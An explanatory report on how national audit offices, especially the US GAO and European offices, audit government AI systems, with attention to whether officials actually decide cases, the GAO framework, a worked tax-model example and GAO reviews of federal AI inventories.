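# How national audit offices audit government use of AI

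## What audit offices do, and what it means for an official to decide

A supreme audit institution is the independent national body that audits a government's accounts and performance, usually reporting to parliament. Examples include Britain's National Audit Office, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Netherlands Court of Audit. These offices originally checked that ministers had spent public money in the amounts and for the purposes parliament had approved. Most now also examine how well public programmes work. As part of this work, several have since about 2020 audited the algorithms and AI systems that agencies use to assess benefit claims, select tax returns for inspection and answer questions from the public. Such an audit can establish whether a system works, what it costs and who is in charge of it. It may also establish whether officials still decide the cases that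 pass through the system, though this is harder to find out and the agency itself may not know.

### How an audit runs

Auditors do two main kinds of work. In a financial audit, they check each year whether a public body's accounts are accurate and its spending lawful, and give a formal opinion. They also test IT general controls, the basic safeguards around any computer system, such as who may access it and how managers approve changes. If a benefits department's software overpays one claimant in ten, its accounts will have a problem, so financial auditors can come across a faulty algorithm without looking for one. In a performance audit, which the UK calls a value-for-money study, auditors examine whether a programme or body pays a sensible price (economy), gets as much as it can for the money (efficiency) and achieves its purpose (effectiveness).

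Most audits of government AI are performance audits. The audit office chooses the subject of each by weighing the money at stake, the risk of failure and the public interest, though legislatures can ask for a particular study, and the GAO does much of its work at the request of Congress. Suppose the office chooses a system that scores disability claims for risk of fraud. The auditors next set their criteria, the standards against which they will judge what they find. For example, the benefits statute may require an individual assessment of each claim, and the department's manual may require a caseworker to read every file. If the auditors adopt no criteria about the caseworker's role, they will probably gather no evidence about it.

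Auditors get their evidence from documents, interviews, samples of case files and the system's logs, and occasionally from running the system on test cases. They then send a draft report to the department, which corrects errors of fact and replies to the recommendations. Audit offices commonly print that reply with the final report. After publication, the audit office and parliament check whether the department carried out the recommendations.

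### Three models of audit office

Who receives the findings depends on how the state has set up its audit office. *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) describes three models. The study is by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports audit offices around the world.

In the legislative model, the office exists mainly to help parliament hold the government to account. The UK's Comptroller and Auditor General heads the National Audit Office and reports to the House of Commons, whose Public Accounts Committee questions senior officials about the findings. Comptrollers used to serve until retirement, but since 2011 they have served a single ten-year term. In some countries with this model, the office cannot publish a report until it has been formally presented to the legislature.

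France uses the jurisdictional model, in which the audit office is also a court. Its Cour des comptes audits public bodies and can hold the people who manage public money personally liable. A 2023 reform brought serious financial misconduct under a single regime. A litigation chamber inside the Cour hears the cases, and a new Financial Court of Appeal hears appeals.

Under the board model, an audit office is led by several members who decide together rather than by a single head. Indonesia's audit board, the BPK, works this way. OECD/IDI treat the model as close to the legislative model because these boards also report to the legislature. The Netherlands Court of Audit is also led by a board and, despite its name, does not try cases.

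### Policy, and how officials carry it out

Auditors in most of these systems may not question the merits of policy. In the UK, the National Audit Act 1983 gives the Comptroller and Auditor General power to examine economy, efficiency and effectiveness, but not the merits of policy objectives. The reasoning is that voters can remove ministers but not auditors. An auditor may not, for example, write that a disability benefit is too generous or that parliament made its conditions too strict.

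The auditor can examine how a department decides who meets the conditions parliament has set, including whether it pays the right people, at what cost, and by a procedure that the law allows. The line between policy and how it is carried out is harder to draw when automation is itself the policy. If a minister announces that computers will settle most claims by a certain year, the auditor cannot question that goal, but can still examine whether the department knew the system's error rate before it began, whether the promised savings arrived, and whether caseworkers do what the department told parliament they do.

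Courts do not always address these questions so directly. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026) explains that under Dutch law a citizen can challenge an individual decision in the administrative courts, but an authority's choice to use an algorithm is not itself a decision that those courts can review. Anyone who objects to the system itself has to go to the civil courts. An audit office does not need a claimant and can look at thousands of cases at once.

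### Four positions an official can hold

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury claims a disability benefit. She sends in a form, her payslips and a medical report, and some weeks later receives a refusal letter. An official may have played any of four roles in the decision to refuse her claim.

The official may have decided alone. In that case, a caseworker read the medical report, rang the doctor about an ambiguous phrase, and concluded that the worker could still do lighter work. The department's computer only stored the file and printed the letter.

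An official may also decide with machine advice. For example, when a caseworker opens a file, the screen already shows a score and a recommendation to refuse. The caseworker reads the report, compares it with the score, and is free to accept or reject the recommendation. Auditors and agencies call this decision support. The system scores, sorts, drafts or recommends, and an official formally takes the decision.

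In the next arrangement, the official approves machine decisions. The system assesses the claim, drafts the refusal and puts it in a queue with sixty others. The official sees a two-line summary and presses a button to approve it. No letter goes out until the official acts, so there is a human in the loop, but pressing the button does not show that the official judged the claim.

Finally, the official may take no part in the individual case. The system assessed the claim overnight and sent the refusal by morning. Officials wrote the rules or chose the model, and an official will read the file if the worker appeals, but nobody judged her claim before the department refused it. This is an automated decision, which can be made with a few hundred fixed rules and need not involve modern AI.

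The worker gets the same letter whether a caseworker weighed the machine's advice or merely approved its decision. The department's records may not distinguish the two either, since both show a named official and a time stamp. The difference lies in how long the caseworker spent, whether they opened the medical report, and how often they depart from what the system proposes. The share of recommendations that officials change is called the override rate. An office can also drift from weighing advice to approving decisions with no change to the software or the manual, because the queue grows or because people tend to accept a machine's output, which is known as automation bias.

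Officials can play different roles within a single system. A department might let the computer pay straightforward claims and send doubtful ones to a caseworker, so the computer decides which claims a person sees. Officials' roles also vary across the Dutch government. In exploratory research from 2018 that Verboeket and van den Brink describe, 48% of the public authorities that responded used algorithms, mostly to flag raised risks such as fraud or early school leaving. Many stressed that a civil servant always reviews or investigates the output before any decision, but this is their own account, and it doesn't show whether civil servants were judging cases or just approving them. Agencies that issue decisions in very large numbers, such as the Tax Administration and the student finance agency, decide many cases by fixed rules without human involvement.

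### The legal test of meaningful human involvement

The benefit claim had four positions, but data protection law recognises only two categories. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person, such as refusing a benefit, or affect them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A benefits agency will normally rely on authorisation by law.

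Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would be easy to avoid if any click counted as human involvement. The European data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines therefore required the involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review". If a caseworker approves every item in the queue, the decisions still fall under Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice widened the article's scope further in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a risk score might arguably be the decision on a benefit claim even though a caseworker takes the final step.

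The UK has kept the distinction but changed its legal consequences. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may generally automate significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. The injured worker's claim rests on a medical report, so the department could fully automate the decision only with her explicit consent or, in practice, where the law requires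 or authorises this and a substantial public interest justifies it. For decisions that don't use sensitive data, Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the bill removed people's existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), initially decides what counts as meaningful human involvement, and it published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) requires the reviewer to have the discretion and authority to alter the decision and enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. The reviewer must also consider the relevant data and complete the review before the decision takes effect, in every case. Spot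 checks do not meet the standard, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Human involvement in designing the system does not count either. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the human took part, and an auditor would want to see that record.

Under the ICO's draft, a system that only applies a rule a human has already set, such as a list of payment cards a shop accepts, is not making a decision of its own. But auditors who want to know whether any official looked at a claim have no reason to exclude such systems.

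The safeguards in Article 22C apply only to decisions that are solely automated. As Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a claimant therefore does not get them if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, however much the AI influenced it. This gives a department some reason to describe its system as decision support, and that description may be wrong. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment tools this way to the ICO, which found that in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. That finding concerns employers, and applying it to public bodies would require evidence of their own practice.

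Huq looks for protection in the duty to make reasonable inquiries before deciding, an older rule of English public law that the House of Lords applied in the *Tameside* case of 1976. Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation may therefore have to inquire into the system's reliability as well as the facts of the claim. But courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient.

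The test is also not settled. Article 22D allows a UK minister, with parliament's approval, to set out in regulations what does and does not count as meaningful human involvement. The same Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is not entirely automated if a human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. In the EU, a proposal known as the Digital Omnibus would turn Article 22 from a right into a statement of when automated decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Governments agreed their negotiating position on the package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

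### Why it matters who decides

People cannot easily object to a machine's part in a decision if they do not know about it. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware of AI uses that affect their rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a larger worry. It argues that states serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people, including officials who apply the law with discretion and soldiers and police who can refuse orders. As AI takes over that work, human influence over institutions could erode through small, individually sensible steps, while ministers and oversight boards keep their formal powers. The paper argues from mechanisms and incentives and offers no measurements from any government. *Why do we need social singularity?*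 (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for ways to measure human influence over large institutions, but acknowledges that outside reference points are often lacking. A benefits office could start by counting the claims that officials actually judged.

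## The US framework and the European catalogue for auditing an AI system

Before 2020, auditors had few criteria for judging an agency's use of AI. Governments and companies had published many lists of principles, but auditors could not work out from a principle such as fairness what to measure or which documents to request. Audit offices have since written guides with that detail. In October 2020 the offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a white paper with a catalogue of audit questions about machine learning, the kind of AI that derives its rules from data instead of following rules that people wrote. The GAO followed in June 2021 with a framework for AI in general. Auditors can use either guide to examine how an agency builds, buys and runs a system, but both offer less help with examining how officials act on its output.

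### The GAO framework

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-21-519SP, 2021) is for managers who run AI systems and the auditors who examine them. GAO staff held 34 interviews, reviewed 68 publications and, in September 2020, ran a two-day forum of 23 experts from government, industry, universities and nonprofit groups. From the practices these sources recommended, staff kept those that at least two independent sources described as important. The forum's participants commented on the draft. This procedure shows that informed people agree on the practices. It does not show whether agencies that follow them make fewer mistakes, and GAO describes no trial on a working system.

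The US framework groups 31 key practices under four principles. Nine concern governance, such as whether the agency has set clear goals for the system, made particular people responsible for it, hired staff who understand it and checked that it is legal. Eight concern data, both the data developers used to build the model and the data the system processes in daily use. Nine concern performance, meaning whether each component and the whole system do what the agency intended, whether errors fall more heavily on some groups, and how people supervise the system. Five concern monitoring after launch, including whether the model is becoming less accurate and whether the agency still needs it.

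Each practice comes with questions and audit procedures, which generally list what to collect, what to review and whom to interview. To assess the reliability of training data, for example, auditors ask how well the data represent the people the system serves. They collect the agency's own reliability checks and samples of the data, statistically analyze the samples, and interview data managers, lawyers, social scientists and others.

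GAO's framework does not set exact evaluation criteria or an acceptable level of performance, because many of these depend on how the system is used. An auditor who finds that a model is wrong in 15% of cases must therefore look elsewhere for a standard. The forum's participants suggested the agency's own objectives, the law and existing technical standards. If the agency never decided how many errors it would tolerate, the auditor can report that as a finding.

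### GAO's practice on human supervision

Under practice 3.9 of the framework, agencies should "define and develop procedures for human supervision of the AI system to ensure accountability". GAO expects closer supervision where an output could have serious consequences, for example for someone's civil rights. It describes three arrangements, taken from guidance published in Singapore. A human in the loop reviews the system's output and makes the final decision. A human on the loop watches the system and can take over, like a driver who changes the route a satnav has planned. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can override it.

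In this scheme, the human in the loop keeps "full control" and the AI only advises. That assumes the official judges each case, but an agency could in good faith also describe caseworkers who merely approve a queue of refusals as humans in the loop.

Auditors who apply the practice ask how the agency decided on the degree of human involvement, what procedures it set up, and how far it has followed them. The last question could lead an auditor to observe officials at work, but most of the evidence that GAO lists, such as written procedures, test plans and descriptions of the user's experience, comes from the system's design and testing. Auditors also check whether the system gives people accurate information that they can interpret. The list of people to interview includes developers, designers, programme managers and test users, but not the officials who work with the system every day. The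 list of evidence omits the override rate. Perhaps its most useful item is the assessment of how work is divided between people and the system, because it may show how many cases each official has to handle.

When GAO presented the framework to the public, it wrote that agencies could use it to "ensure that humans run the system". Only one of the framework's 31 practices deals directly with human supervision, though some systems may depend on it heavily. One participant in the forum suggested a high level of human supervision for systems that current tests cannot show to be trustworthy. For such systems, officials are the safeguard against errors that testing missed, so an auditor has more reason to check whether they catch any.

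### The five-office catalogue

Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, says in its announcement *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that the five European offices drew on their audits of ordinary software projects, pilot audits of machine learning, and research. Their catalogue sets out risks and suggests audit tests for them, and a spreadsheet tool lets auditors assemble a questionnaire for each audit. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, the offices wrote for auditors with some knowledge of quantitative methods but did not assume expertise in machine learning.

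Several of the risks come from how the people involved in a project work together. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), one of the five, explains that developers often concentrate on raising a numerical measure of performance and neglect whether the model is lawful, fair and open to scrutiny. Developers also seldom own the model within the decision-making process, and the owners may not explain their requirements to them. The agency can then end up with a model that raises costs and slows routine work. An agency without its own specialists may take on a commercial model without knowing how to maintain it or check that it complies with the law.

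Beckstrom, chief data scientist of the Norwegian audit office's innovation lab, suggests in the summary *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that auditors start with simple questions, such as whether the agency had a clear goal and who will maintain the model once the consultants leave. Auditors check that developers did not test the model on the records used to train it, and that they used no more personal information than they needed. They ask for program code with explanatory comments, records of the hardware and software, the reasons for choosing this type of model over others, and a plan for maintaining it in use. They also check whether the agency has staff who understand the model. Good records let an auditor with enough technical knowledge judge whether someone else could reproduce the model. Auditors also examine how the model treats different groups, because a carelessly built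 model may amplify a slight bias in its data.

The offices updated the catalogue in 2023, and Brazil's audit office now takes part. The NAO divides the current version into governance and accountability, data, model development, evaluation before launch, change control (how the agency manages changes to the system) and live operation. In its question list for assessing responsible AI, Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, cites the catalogue and a five-part Dutch framework that also covers simpler systems. The Swiss Federal Audit Office (2026) issued the first version of its own AI audit guide in May, and wants agencies to show that their spending on AI brings benefits within a reasonable time.

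These accounts of the catalogue contain little about the officials who use a model's output. Beckstrom discusses bias and the danger of producing wrong decisions in large numbers, but not whether a person who receives a score weighs it. The closest related topic is the gap between owners and developers, since officials may receive a score they cannot interpret if their agency never told the developers how it would be used. An auditor could cover how officials use scores when examining live operation, but may have to add questions about it.

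### A tax model under both instruments

Suppose a tax agency receives 100,000 returns from small businesses. A supplier has trained a model on the results of past inspections, and the model scores every return. The 4,000 highest-scoring returns go to ten officials, who decide whether to inspect each one.

An auditor can test such a model or check the tests the agency has already run. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, call these direct assessment and indirect verification. They work at an auditing company and base their own procedure on indirect verification. This method is efficient for large audits, and auditors do not have to give an impartial opinion on their own tests. They accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. An audit of the tax model needs both methods.

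The auditor starts with the system's purpose. Both instruments call for a clear goal. A system meant to find the most unpaid tax would send officials to different businesses than one meant to find the most incorrect returns, because a few large firms may account for much of the missing money. The auditor can use documents and interviews to establish which goal the agency chose, who approved it, whether the supplier knew about it and who is now responsible for the model.

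An auditor can answer only some of the questions about data from documents. The agency's records would show that the training data came from past inspections, which is a problem because inspectors found errors only where they looked. If they concentrated on restaurants, the data will contain many faulty returns from restaurants and few from dentists, whether or not dentists are more honest. GAO describes a similar effect in a study of policing software, which picked out poor and minority areas for police attention regardless of their true crime rates. To find out how much this affects the tax model, the auditor needs the data themselves and, ideally, the results of inspecting some randomly chosen returns.

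The auditor next checks the model's performance. The supplier might report that 2,400 of the 4,000 flagged returns contained serious errors, so 60% of the flags were right. That figure is unreliable if the supplier tested the model on returns also used to train it, because a model does better on cases it has already seen. The auditor has to compare the training and test records to confirm that they were separate, even if the supplier's documents say so. The 60% also leaves out the errors that the model missed. If 5,000 of the 100,000 returns contained serious errors, the model found only 48% of them, but calculating that share requires checking a sample of the returns it did not flag. GAO also tells auditors to run test cases through the model to see whether they can reproduce the reported results. For that they need a working copy of the model, its settings and someone able to run it.

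Comparing error rates between groups may be harder still, because an agency may lack the data. The tax agency, for example, may hold none on race. One participant in the forum pointed out that an organisation that doesn't record gender is plainly not testing for gender discrimination, and the same goes for race. Another suggested estimating race and ethnicity from surnames and addresses. An auditor could do this with tax returns and compare averages across groups, although the estimates would be wrong for many individual taxpayers.

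After launch, the model scores returns that differ from the ones it was trained on. GAO calls a change in the incoming data "data drift". Its example is a system trained on 2019 traffic data, which might not have been useful in 2020 because the pandemic reduced traffic. The pandemic also made tax returns for 2020 unusual. People who cheat may also learn which patterns the model detects and change what they report. A monitoring plan shows how much drift the agency would accept and how often it planned to check. To find out whether drift occurred, the auditor has to compare returns and scores from different years, using a change log to identify which version of the model was running at the time.

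Finally, the auditor checks how the ten officials handle flagged returns, starting with what the manual tells them to do. If staffing records show that they have 20 working days for the 4,000 flags, each official must handle 20 a day, which leaves about 22 minutes per flag. That is the most time they could have spent on average, and they may have spent much less. To find out whether they ever disagree with the model, the auditor needs a log of the flags they dropped and why. Participants in the GAO forum warned that agencies may not document when people accept or discard a model's output, and that this makes an audit harder.

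Suppose the log exists and shows that officials dropped 80 of the 4,000 flags, or 2%. To interpret that figure, the auditor needs to compare it with the model's error rate. The model was wrong about 1,600 of the returns, so officials opened at least 1,520 inspections of businesses whose returns contained no serious error. Some of those returns may have looked suspicious to any careful reader, and inspections are partly meant to check such suspicions. But the comparison gives the auditor a reason to ask what the officials' review adds, although only a test of their behaviour would fully answer that. GAO's procedures for human supervision do not include the comparison.

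Complaints and appeals are another source of evidence. Participants in the GAO forum advised auditors to look at who objects to a system's decisions, how the agency responds and whether it corrects the system afterwards. This evidence can arrive late. One participant's organisation took five years to resolve disputes, and another had a seven-year backlog of appeals.

### Whether auditors have the skills

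Comparing training sets and re-running a model go beyond ordinary audit work such as reading plans and interviewing managers. Staff at the five offices differ in emphasis on how much expertise the catalogue demands. Beckstrom argues that auditing an algorithm does not necessarily require highly specialised knowledge, because much of it resembles any project audit. The NAO wants auditors to understand the principles of machine learning, common programming languages and the basics of cloud computing. Both can be right, since an auditor could establish the tax model's purpose without programming but would need some to check its error rate. An office can also audit governance first and leave the model for later, as Australia's did.

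Participants in the GAO forum thought auditors may lack the expertise for the technical part of an audit. One participant who worked on cybersecurity audits said the team understood security and compliance but needed data scientists to interpret the algorithms. Reading a system's code is especially slow, and one participant said such an audit could take up to five years. The forum recommended partnerships with specialists, and one participant mentioned a US programme that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities.

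Hiring is difficult across government. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing*, Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz (2025) argue that audit offices will have to adapt their staff and technology. They cite a finding that fewer than 1% of US graduates specialising in AI chose government over universities or companies, and note that the US tax agency has depended on temporary staff for data science. They describe their study as conceptual and exploratory, and a review of documents cannot show how many audit offices could run the tests that the tax model needs.

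The offices discussed AI at the 2025 congress of the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), their worldwide association. Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* reports a survey of more than 60 offices, 90% of which planned to use AI in their own audits. Respondents were concerned about data quality, opaque algorithms and digital literacy. The survey asked about auditors' own use of AI, so it is weak evidence about their ability to audit AI systems. An office that builds its own models will employ people who could examine an agency's models, but an auditor can check invoices with a commercial AI tool without learning how to test such a tool.

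Delegates also listed skills gaps and the difficulty of interpreting complex models among the obstacles to using AI. According to Du, however, the Norwegian office's chief data scientist told delegates that auditing AI is familiar work, because AI is an IT system and auditors already audit those. He proposed four questions for auditors, none of which concerns the official who uses the output: why the agency introduced AI, whether its assumptions were reasonable, whether the system is transparent and explainable, and whether the agency has dealt with bias.

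GAO, which wrote the US framework, is still building its own AI capacity. Its *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, covers its internal use of AI. GAO rates itself as foundational, developing or advanced in five areas. It has not reached advanced in any of them, and its data and infrastructure are still foundational. It plans AI training for all staff and wants to recruit and keep people with AI expertise. These ratings do not measure how well GAO audits other agencies' systems, though the two kinds of work probably draw on some of the same specialists.

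### Access to suppliers' models and data

Even a skilled auditor needs access to the system being audited. An audit office can usually demand an agency's own documents, but the agency may have no right to its supplier's code or training data. Participants in the GAO forum said suppliers resist sharing these because they may fear that someone will reverse-engineer their product, and because the training data may contain private information, such as medical records.

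GAO says an agency that buys an AI system should use the contract to secure access to the data, the model and its parameters, and the supplier's test results. The agency has to do this before it signs, perhaps years before an audit. Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the government keeps the right to access and test these systems, including every released version of proprietary components, when a specific audit, investigation or court case makes this necessary. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, found no common international guidelines on how public bodies should buy AI, although the European Commission has published standard contract clauses for discussion.

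Without such a clause, the auditor of the tax model could still send made-up returns through the live system and compare the scores. If two returns differ only in the postcode and get very different scores, the auditor knows that the postcode affects the score, even without seeing inside the model. This method does not reveal what data the supplier used, or whether the supplier tested the model on the same returns used to train it.

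GAO depends on suppliers too. For commercial models, it plans to rely on security controls around the model, contract terms and the supplier's assurances. It also plans to draft standard clauses for its AI contracts, which it says are meant to protect its own data. A right to test the supplier's model would need a different kind of clause.

### Language models and agents

The two instruments were written when AI in government mostly meant models trained for a single task, such as the tax model. It scores every return, and an inspection shows whether the score was right. Agencies can now also buy general-purpose language models, which might draft a letter to a taxpayer or summarise a file for an official. There is no single correct summary of a file, and the model may produce a different one each time. GAO wants performance metrics to be "precise, consistent, and reproducible", and such metrics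 are hard to define for this kind of output.

The questions about training data are also hard to answer. Five of GAO's practices concern the data that developers used to build a model, but a tax agency that rents a language model generally cannot see the text the supplier trained it on. The supplier may also replace the model with a new version, so that last year's test results apply to a system the agency no longer uses.

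Auditors can test how well the model does its task. They might take 200 tax files, ask experienced officials to list the facts that matter in each, and count how many of the model's summaries leave one out. This test also helps show how far the model, rather than the official, determines the decision. An official who reads only the summary sees only the facts the model selected, and may judge the case carefully but on incomplete information. The official's log would show a thoughtful decision, and even a healthy override rate would not reveal the omission.

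Agents are even harder to audit. An agent is software in which a language model carries out a series of steps, such as looking up a taxpayer's record, requesting a missing document and proposing to close the case. Small errors in early steps can grow in later ones, so auditors learn little from testing each step separately. An official who approves the final proposal may never see the steps that led to it. The auditor would need a full log of what the agent did and a way to tell which parts the official opened.

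Brand and colleagues propose an audit framework for audit offices with separate guidance for large language models, because they think these models increase risk. GAO also has rules for its own use of AI. Its 2026 strategy requires staff to review AI-generated content before it informs an audit, ground it in sources they can verify, and disclose it. GAO also intends to build AI agents for its own work.

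## US audits of federal agencies' lists of AI uses

Auditors need to know which AI systems agencies use before they can test them. US law requires most federal agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, and GAO has examined these inventories in several reviews since 2023. The reviews show how quickly civilian agencies are adopting AI and how poorly some of them track it. They include much less information about who decides the cases that the listed systems handle, partly because agencies do not have to record that information.

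### Where the duty comes from

In December 2020, President Trump issued Executive Order 13960, which directed federal agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI unless these were classified or sensitive. Congress wrote this requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. According to GAO, agencies must keep an inventory, share it with other agencies and make it public.

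The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, decides the details. Its current rules on how agencies govern AI are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out the contents of the inventory. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, described the reporting process as similar to the previous administration's but slimmer.

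OMB exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from the inventory. Other agencies can leave out AI in national security systems and most AI for research, but they must list research AI that already controls or significantly influences a decision about individuals. GAO does not have to publish an inventory either, because the legal definition of an agency excludes it.

Agencies' lists may also omit simple automation, because the legal definition of AI covers systems that learn from data and systems that do tasks requiring human-like perception, planning or communication. A program that automatically refuses benefit claims under a few hundred fixed rules would probably not qualify.

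Agencies may report 20 kinds of common AI use collectively instead of listing each use separately. These include transcribing meetings, drafting documents, writing code and summarising long reports. A use needs its own entry if it is high-impact, a category explained below. If summarising claim files is not classed as high-impact, a caseworker could spend all day reading AI summaries of them and the inventory would show only that the agency uses AI to summarise reports.

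Each entry has up to 23 general fields. The agency names the system, the bureau that uses it and the stage it has reached. It explains in its own words what problem the system should solve, what benefits it expects and what the system outputs. It also gives the start date and any supplier, describes the data behind the model, and states whether the system involves personal information and whether the model uses demographic variables. No field records who makes the decision, how many cases the system handles or how often officials depart from its output.

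Agencies may omit a use, or some details of it, from the public version of their list where the law allows, but OMB forbids withholding anything to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

### High-impact AI

An agency's statement of whether a use is high-impact is the closest an inventory comes to recording who decides. Vought defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says this covers interests including health, critical infrastructure and access to critical government services. It adds that agencies must assess the impact and use of the output, not the underlying technology.

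A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. In this respect the US test is harder to avoid than the UK safeguards, which stop applying once a human is meaningfully involved. If a system's score is the main reason a caseworker refuses the injured worker's claim, the system is high-impact even though the caseworker makes the decision.

But agencies have to judge what counts as a principal basis. Vought notes that AI may be part of a decision process in a sensitive area without its output being a principal basis for the decision. An agency could therefore say that its caseworkers treat the score as one factor among several, and the inventory would not require it to support this by reporting how often they override the score. OMB presumes some categories of use to be high-impact. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must explain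 why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

A "yes" leaves the official's role open as well, since it covers decision support and automated decisions alike.

The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven minimum practices that agencies must follow for high-impact AI: testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, appeals, consultation with users and the public, and "additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability". The National Law Review summarises the oversight requirement as AI training and appropriate safeguards for human intervention.

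Agencies report on these practices in nine extra fields, which apply only to high-impact uses that are fully deployed. Three of the fields concern the official's role: whether operators have enough training to interpret and act on the output, whether the system has a fail-safe, and whether people can appeal. All three are multiple choice, so an agency could truthfully answer yes to each even if its caseworkers approve the system's refusals in bulk.

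Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. Small pilots are exempt. The Chief AI Officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report each waiver to OMB.

### Missing and wrong entries across government

In December 2023 GAO published a review of AI use at 23 civilian agencies. The review left out the Department of Defense because GAO had covered its AI in other recent reports. Three agencies said they had no uses for AI. The other 20 listed about 1,200 uses, but most were still plans, and the agencies reported only about 200 as in use at the time.

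GAO compared the inventories with the federal instructions and interviewed officials. Five of the 20 agencies had given comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 had some incomplete or inaccurate data, such as entries without the stage of development. Two had listed systems they later decided were not AI. GAO also checked whether 23 agencies had met their wider duties under executive orders, law and guidance. Ten had met all of them, 12 had met some and one was exempt.

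GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including one each to 15 agencies to correct their inventories. Ten of the 19 agreed with their recommendations. The others agreed in part, disagreed or took no position. OMB agreed with one recommendation and disagreed with another.

Comparing an inventory with its instructions is a good way to find blank fields, but it is less likely to reveal a system the agency never listed. It also does not show whether officials work as an entry describes.

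GAO's July 2025 review covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. GAO selected 12 agencies that had publicly reported such uses and analysed the inventories of 11, since Defense is exempt from the inventory requirement. The 11 agencies' AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative uses rose from 32 to 282. Because GAO chose agencies that had already reported generative AI, these growth rates may not hold for the government as a whole. GAO checked for duplicate and missing entries, asked the agencies to confirm which uses were generative, and judged the data reliable enough for a general overview.

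Of the 282 uses of generative AI, 61% supported agencies' internal work, such as improving written communications and finding information. Another 15% concerned government services and 9% health. More than half were still being planned, bought or developed. The Department of Energy and NASA both listed fewer AI uses in 2024 than in 2023, which their officials attributed to a clearer definition of research in the new guidance on what to count.

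### The tax agency's inventory

In a March 2026 report, GAO examined one agency's inventory more closely, that of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. GAO used the IRS's internal inventory, which is longer than the public one. It checked the entries for blank fields and inconsistent dates, then used documents and interviews to look for systems that the IRS had left out. The audit took almost two years.

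The IRS listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022. By June 2025 it listed 126, 77 of them still in development. It had marked 65 of the 126 as sensitive or as research that it did not have to publish. Of the other 61, only 25 appeared as individual entries in the inventory published in January 2026 by the Treasury, the IRS's parent department. IRS officials said the Treasury or the staff responsible for the systems had wanted to withhold some of the 61. GAO published details of 57 publishable uses in a supplement to its report.

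GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development. The IRS listed three uses of one tool in a single entry. It had built the tool to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units had since begun using it to select returns they thought likely to be wrong. GAO wanted the three uses listed separately because its framework advises agencies to reassess a system before using it in a new setting. IRS officials disagreed because the uses had a similar goal. But each unit has its own officials, who may treat the tool's scores differently, and a shared entry would not show this.

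Some systems were missing from the inventory. The IRS pays ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials said they had not known the company used AI. The Criminal Investigation unit had not listed several tools that gather online information to build criminal cases. Its officials said the 2024 rules on commercial tools had been unclear, and they planned to submit seven more uses. GAO also learned that the purchasing office had not searched all of the agency's existing contracts for AI. The IRS already owned AI software that could search the contracts' full text, and had listed it in the inventory.

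Some systems appeared in the inventory late. In November 2022 the IRS began work on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of its systems, but it did not add the tool to the inventory until June 2025.

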